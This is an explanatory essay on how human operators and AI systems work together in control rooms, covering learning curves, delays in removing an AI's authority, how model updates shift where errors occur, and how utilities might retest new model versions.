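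Teams improved with practice in the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues ran. The share of wrong answers in the discussion rounds fell from 28% to 18%, though some of this may have come from getting used to the format. Teams were slower to learn when to take authority away from the AI. In another part of the game, an AI could answer by itself unless its team muted it, and 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment. This is a harsh standard, because only someone who knew the questions in advance could have chosen that moment. But operators may also wait too long to take authority away from an AI that acts by itself, and the consequences would be more serious than lost points.

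### What one-off experiments miss

Short experiments can underestimate how well a human-AI team would perform with more practice. Suppose a team gets 60% of its first twenty cases right, 75% of the next twenty and 90% of the last twenty, for an average of 75%. If the AI alone gets 80% right, a study that reports only averages will show the team performing 5 percentage points worse than the AI, even though the team was 10 points better in the last twenty cases.

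A review by Berger and colleagues found that most experiments gave participants about 30 cases and no feedback, and they think this has made the evidence on human-AI teams too pessimistic. Of the ten studies with feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The researchers also looked at three studies for which they had data on every case, and found that participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had information that helped them judge it.

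Control room operators have far more time to learn than these participants did, so their teams might do better than those in the average experiment. But operators may learn little from the extra years where they can't see the results of their decisions, and after long experience with an AI that is nearly always right, they may stop checking it.

### Changing the procedures

Procedures set out who may accept a recommendation, what to check first and whom to call when the AI fails. Swissgrid took about five months in 2025 to move its Optimizer from giving advice to running on autopilot, and Google took two years to move from AI advice on data-centre cooling to direct AI control. Each company was changing one task, on equipment or in markets it already managed, and had used an earlier version of the tool.

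A human-AI team probably takes longer to build when its tasks affect other companies. Roggatz and colleagues describe a European grid in which 40 transmission system operators from 36 countries coordinate under company procedures, national rules and European agreements. If an AI proposes a switching change that sends more power through a neighbour's lines, the neighbour has to know who can approve it and who can cancel it. EU rules already require operators from different companies to train together, and these sessions would be a good place to try out a new procedure.

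Air traffic control may need the longest transition. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reported in 2023 that, after Project Bluebird's shadow trials, controllers might test the technology in operation for several years before NATS considered an automated system. Controllers who started training that year could have qualified before the operational tests began.

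A utility can draft procedures while it tests the AI, but it can't finish them until it knows the AI's weaknesses. For example, if the AI proves unreliable during maintenance, the procedures have to require operators to check its plans more carefully at those times. The utility then has to train operators on the final procedures.

### When an update moves the errors

A more accurate AI can make a team worse if it makes different mistakes from the ones operators have learned to expect. Here is how that could happen in 100 cases:

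| | Old AI | New AI at first | New AI after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's errors | 20, all in storms | 10, all during maintenance | 10, all during maintenance |
| What the operator checks | Storms | Storms | Maintenance |
| Errors the operator corrects | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Team's accuracy | 98% | 90% | 99% |

The update halves the AI's errors, but the team makes five times as many as before until the operator learns where to look.

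In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects the performance of the people working with it. Online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. If Marvin was originally wrong about blue squares, for instance, a compatible update might leave it wrong only about small blue squares, so what the workers had learned about its errors was still useful. An incompatible update made Marvin more accurate overall but introduced errors on objects it used to get right. Teams with the incompatible update did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate AI, while compatible updates improved results.

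The task was simple, and the workers were not trained operators, who might spot a new pattern of errors sooner or might have stronger habits to unlearn. The experiment also predates today's language models, whose errors are harder to sum up in a rule like "wrong about blue squares". People who never worked out such a rule would have less to unlearn, but they would also have been worse at catching errors from the start.

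Developers can train a new model to avoid mistakes the old one didn't make, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the training to individual users, so that the model gave up less accuracy to stay compatible with what each user knew. This improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. The study does not show how long people need to relearn a new model's errors.

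Before installing an update, a utility can check for new errors by running both versions on the same past cases. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the new version fixes 60 old errors and introduces 20 new ones. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, but operators will not expect the 20 new errors. If most of them involve maintenance, the utility can warn operators and let them practise on those cases first. Otherwise, operators have to find the pattern themselves. If errors occurred only once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who received 50 recommendations a day would need about 100 working days to see five errors, even if they noticed every one.

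### Can people and tests keep up with new models?

AI companies release new language models every few months, which is less time than almost any of these periods. At two releases a year, a controller who trains for three years would see six new versions before qualifying. The basic skills would still be useful, but lessons about a particular model's weaknesses would be out of date.

Safety tests have a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests can support a claim about reliability only if they all use the same version of the software, and that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing. If a utility had to restart its 30,000 hours with every version, it would need at least four desks to finish within a year, seven to finish within six months and 14 to finish within three. Finishing within six months or less would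 also miss part of the year's weather.

Starting from zero each time is probably too strict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, developed a way to carry over part of the evidence when engineers have good reason to think a change has not made things worse. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and now has to drive in spring and summer. When they assumed 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 earlier scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 new ones.

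The old evidence was therefore worth about an eighth as much as new evidence, and each addition of old evidence helped less than the last. The calculation covers a change of season with the same software, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. For a new language model, it would be harder to justify 90% confidence that nothing important had become worse.

The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation when the core behaviour or the system's authority changes. It adds that a better average benchmark score is not enough reason to install an update. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), retraining, new data and new tools can each invalidate earlier evidence, so even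 an unchanged model may need new tests after its supplier connects it to another database.

A utility can skip some versions of a model. It could keep one version for a year, meanwhile test its successor in a shadow trial, and switch after operators have practised with the new one. The drawback is that operators work with an older model, which may make errors the new one would avoid. This matters more when AI is improving quickly. The utility would also still need a way to install urgent security fixes. Swissgrid has chosen to improve its Optimizer continuously, which is easier to justify for a narrow task whose results operators check regularly.

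The safeguards can change more slowly than the AI. If the action check, relays and fallback stay the same, most of the evidence about them remains valid when the utility installs a new model, although engineers must confirm that the new model does not produce kinds of commands that the check was not designed to test. The utility then has to prove much less about each model, so frequent updates are more practical for an AI whose proposed actions must pass a strong check than for one whose safety depends on its own judgement.

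### Nobody has followed operators for years

None of these experiments followed a team of professional operators working with the same AI for even one year. Most research does not follow people for long. Nixon and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies of human-AI collaboration in learning, most of which tested people only once. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should judge AI by how its work with people develops over time, because an answer people like today can encourage them to rely on the AI too much later.

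As a result, no one knows whether operators catch more of an AI's errors after three years than after three months. They may learn its weaknesses, or they may lose the skill and habit of checking its work. It is also unclear how long a team takes to recover from an update that changes where the AI makes errors, or how much knowledge the team loses when experienced operators retire and their replacements have never run the system without AI.

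A company that already uses AI in its control room could find out by repeating the simulator test with wrong recommendations every three months and adding cases in which operators have to work without the AI. If eight operators each received 25 wrong recommendations, each round would include 200 of them. If the operators caught 80%, the margin of error would be about 5 or 6 percentage points, or somewhat more if the operators differed widely. That is precise enough to detect a large decline after an update, and several years of tests would show whether the team was improving.
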